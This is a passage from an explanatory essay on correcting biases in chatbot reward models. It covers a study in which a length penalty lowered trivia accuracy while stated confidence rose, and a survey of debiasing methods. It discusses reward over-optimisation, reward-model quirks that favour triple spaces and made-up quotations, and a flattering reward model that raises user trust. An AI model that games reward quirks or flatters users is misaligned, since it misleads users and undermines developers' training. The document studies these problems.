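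The theorem has an exception when the benchmark's answers come from the chatbot that the developer plans to train. The developer can then estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads the chatbot to write answers that it hardly ever wrote before, which is when over-optimisation is most likely.

### What evidence would be enough?

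A second theorem shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart if they train a chatbot on each reward and measure both the true reward and every other spurious feature in the trained chatbots' answers. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. To apply the theorem, developers still have to know what the true reward is and which features are spurious.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two chatbots from different model families. Developers should report changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, along with the spread of the scores. If the full correction makes the chatbot worse, they should try weaker versions. If one helps, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, the feature probably had some value.

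Even a developer who follows this advice can conclude only that none of the measured features changed, and it is hard to guess which others to measure. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the reward model they used in their experiment, which found that the model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with a made-up quotation from a named official.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

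In that experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot with a reward model from Skywork. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and repeated the training four times at each setting. They then tested the chatbot on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions, for which they also asked it how confident it was in each answer.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
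|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Under the heavier penalty, the chatbot claimed to be 84% confident on average but was right only 41% of the time. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty must be responsible. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

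Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful substitution, in which training shifts from favoring length to favoring confidence. The evidence that accuracy fell is convincing, although the size of the fall is uncertain (the 95% interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52%). The evidence for a shift to confidence is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether confidence influenced the rewards more after the penalty. Sycophancy, the other bias they tracked, showed no reliable change.

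The penalty may also have been too strong. Without it, training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, so there may have been little length bias to correct, though a 256-token cap limited how long the answers could get. The penalty was a fixed amount that the researchers had not fitted to the reward model's own length bias. They acknowledge testing only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

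Because trivia questions have known answers, the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on how long anyone thinks a response should be. For the same reason, we can't use the experiment to decide how long an explanation of the tides should be.

### How well have published methods been tested?

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections by having five reward models choose the best of several answers, then comparing each model's choices before and after the correction. With Huang and colleagues' method, the new choices won slightly more than half the comparisons for two reward models and slightly less than half for two others. The fifth showed no clear difference.

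The other correction, removing a padding direction, did better. The new choices won 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein helped develop this method. The win rates in both tests are length-controlled, so they share the weakness of Huang's training results.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success by their definition. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but didn't report what happened to other spurious features. The remaining thirteen never measured the true reward of the resulting answers. None of the 30 checked whether the chatbot had become more confident.

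This leaves the methods largely unproven, but it doesn't show that they fail. The "true reward" in the survey is also always a stand-in, such as a win rate or benchmark accuracy. A method could fully meet the survey's standard, and we still wouldn't know whether the stand-in was the right one.

### What each account counts as more correct

The three accounts of the true reward give "more correct" different meanings, so they require different evidence.

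| Account | What "more correct" means | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The scores are closer to a fact that holds whether or not anyone rates the answers | Better scores where someone can check the answers independently, and a reason to think the correction works equally well elsewhere |
| Procedural constructivism | The scores are closer to the verdicts of a suitable procedure | A closer match with the verdicts of people who have gone through that procedure, on answers not used to fit the correction |
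| Aggregation view | The scores are closer to a chosen summary of the relevant people's preferences | A closer match with the choices of a representative sample of those people, combined by a rule chosen in advance |

An aggregationist who wants to count the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users can treat the agreement with the Arena as direct evidence. A realist can use it only if those users are good at recognising quality. A constructivist would ask whether they had time to read both answers and knew the relevant facts, since someone who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may well vote for the chatbot that agrees.

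The same correction can also make the reward more accurate on one account and less accurate on another. If a constructivist adopts the newspaper editor's standard, B should lead A by 0.3, and the corrected scores are exactly right. By the teacher's standard, A should lead by 0.2, so the corrected margin is off by 0.5 and the original by only 0.4. If an aggregationist wants the plain average of the raters' own scores, A's original lead of 0.6 is exactly right and the correction introduces an error of 0.9.

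Expert raters don't necessarily solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same answers about mental health using shared criteria. Their agreement was poor, between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Through interviews, the researchers traced the consistent differences to incompatible clinical approaches, not carelessness. A developer who corrected a reward model to match one of these psychiatrists could easily move it further from another.

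### Judging a reward by its results

On the instrumental view, a reward is a training tool, so we should stop asking whether it is true. One reward is better than another if it produces a better chatbot. A piano teacher may praise a pupil for playing slowly, even though nobody wants to hear the piece played slowly at the concert. The praise is good if the pupil ends up playing well, and it isn't a false statement about music.

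Computer scientists have long used rewards this way. Lamparth and colleagues mention 2010 work by Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, who changed an AI agent's reward to make up for the agent's limitations. An agent that can't plan far ahead may achieve more of the designer's goal when rewarded for something other than that goal.

This view easily handles the overcorrected chatbot in Lamparth and colleagues' proof. The original reward contains an extra error, but it produces a more accurate chatbot, so the developer should keep it. The developer can also use different corrections for different chatbots without having to explain how they could all be true.

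One objection is that calling a reward "better" also requires a standard. Sorg and colleagues could call one reward better than another because the designer's goal was given. In the proof, accuracy was the goal by stipulation. Nobody has specified the goal of a general-purpose chatbot in advance. When Huang and colleagues reported that their correction produced better chatbots, they relied mainly on a judge whose preference for length had been removed, and using a different judge might have changed the result.

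Suppose a developer trains one chatbot to explain the tides in the style of A and another in the style of B. Readers of the first can then answer 70% of questions about the tides and readers of the second 64%, but the first explanation takes a minute longer to read. Anyone can check these results. To say which chatbot is better, though, we have to decide whether six percentage points are worth a minute. The raters had no settled view on that trade-off when they scored answers, so the instrumental view leaves us with the same problem when we score chatbots.

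An instrumentalist can reply that this is still progress. We can measure how much readers learn, how long they take and how many mistakes they pick up, whereas nobody can measure a latent reward. Measuring outcomes can also reveal harms that ratings miss, such as people being less willing to apologise after receiving one-sided advice about a quarrel. And other people can criticise a goal more easily when a developer states it openly than when it is hidden inside a length correction.

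These are good reasons to judge rewards by their results, but they don't show that a debiased reward is more correct. An instrumentalist can say that shorter answers served a particular goal, but not that raters had overvalued length by 0.9. Instrumentalism also gives us no reason to reject a bad goal. In the advice experiments, people trusted the AI more when it took the user's side, so a company that wanted to maximise trust could call a flattering reward model the better tool. To explain what is wrong with that goal, we would need one of the other three accounts.
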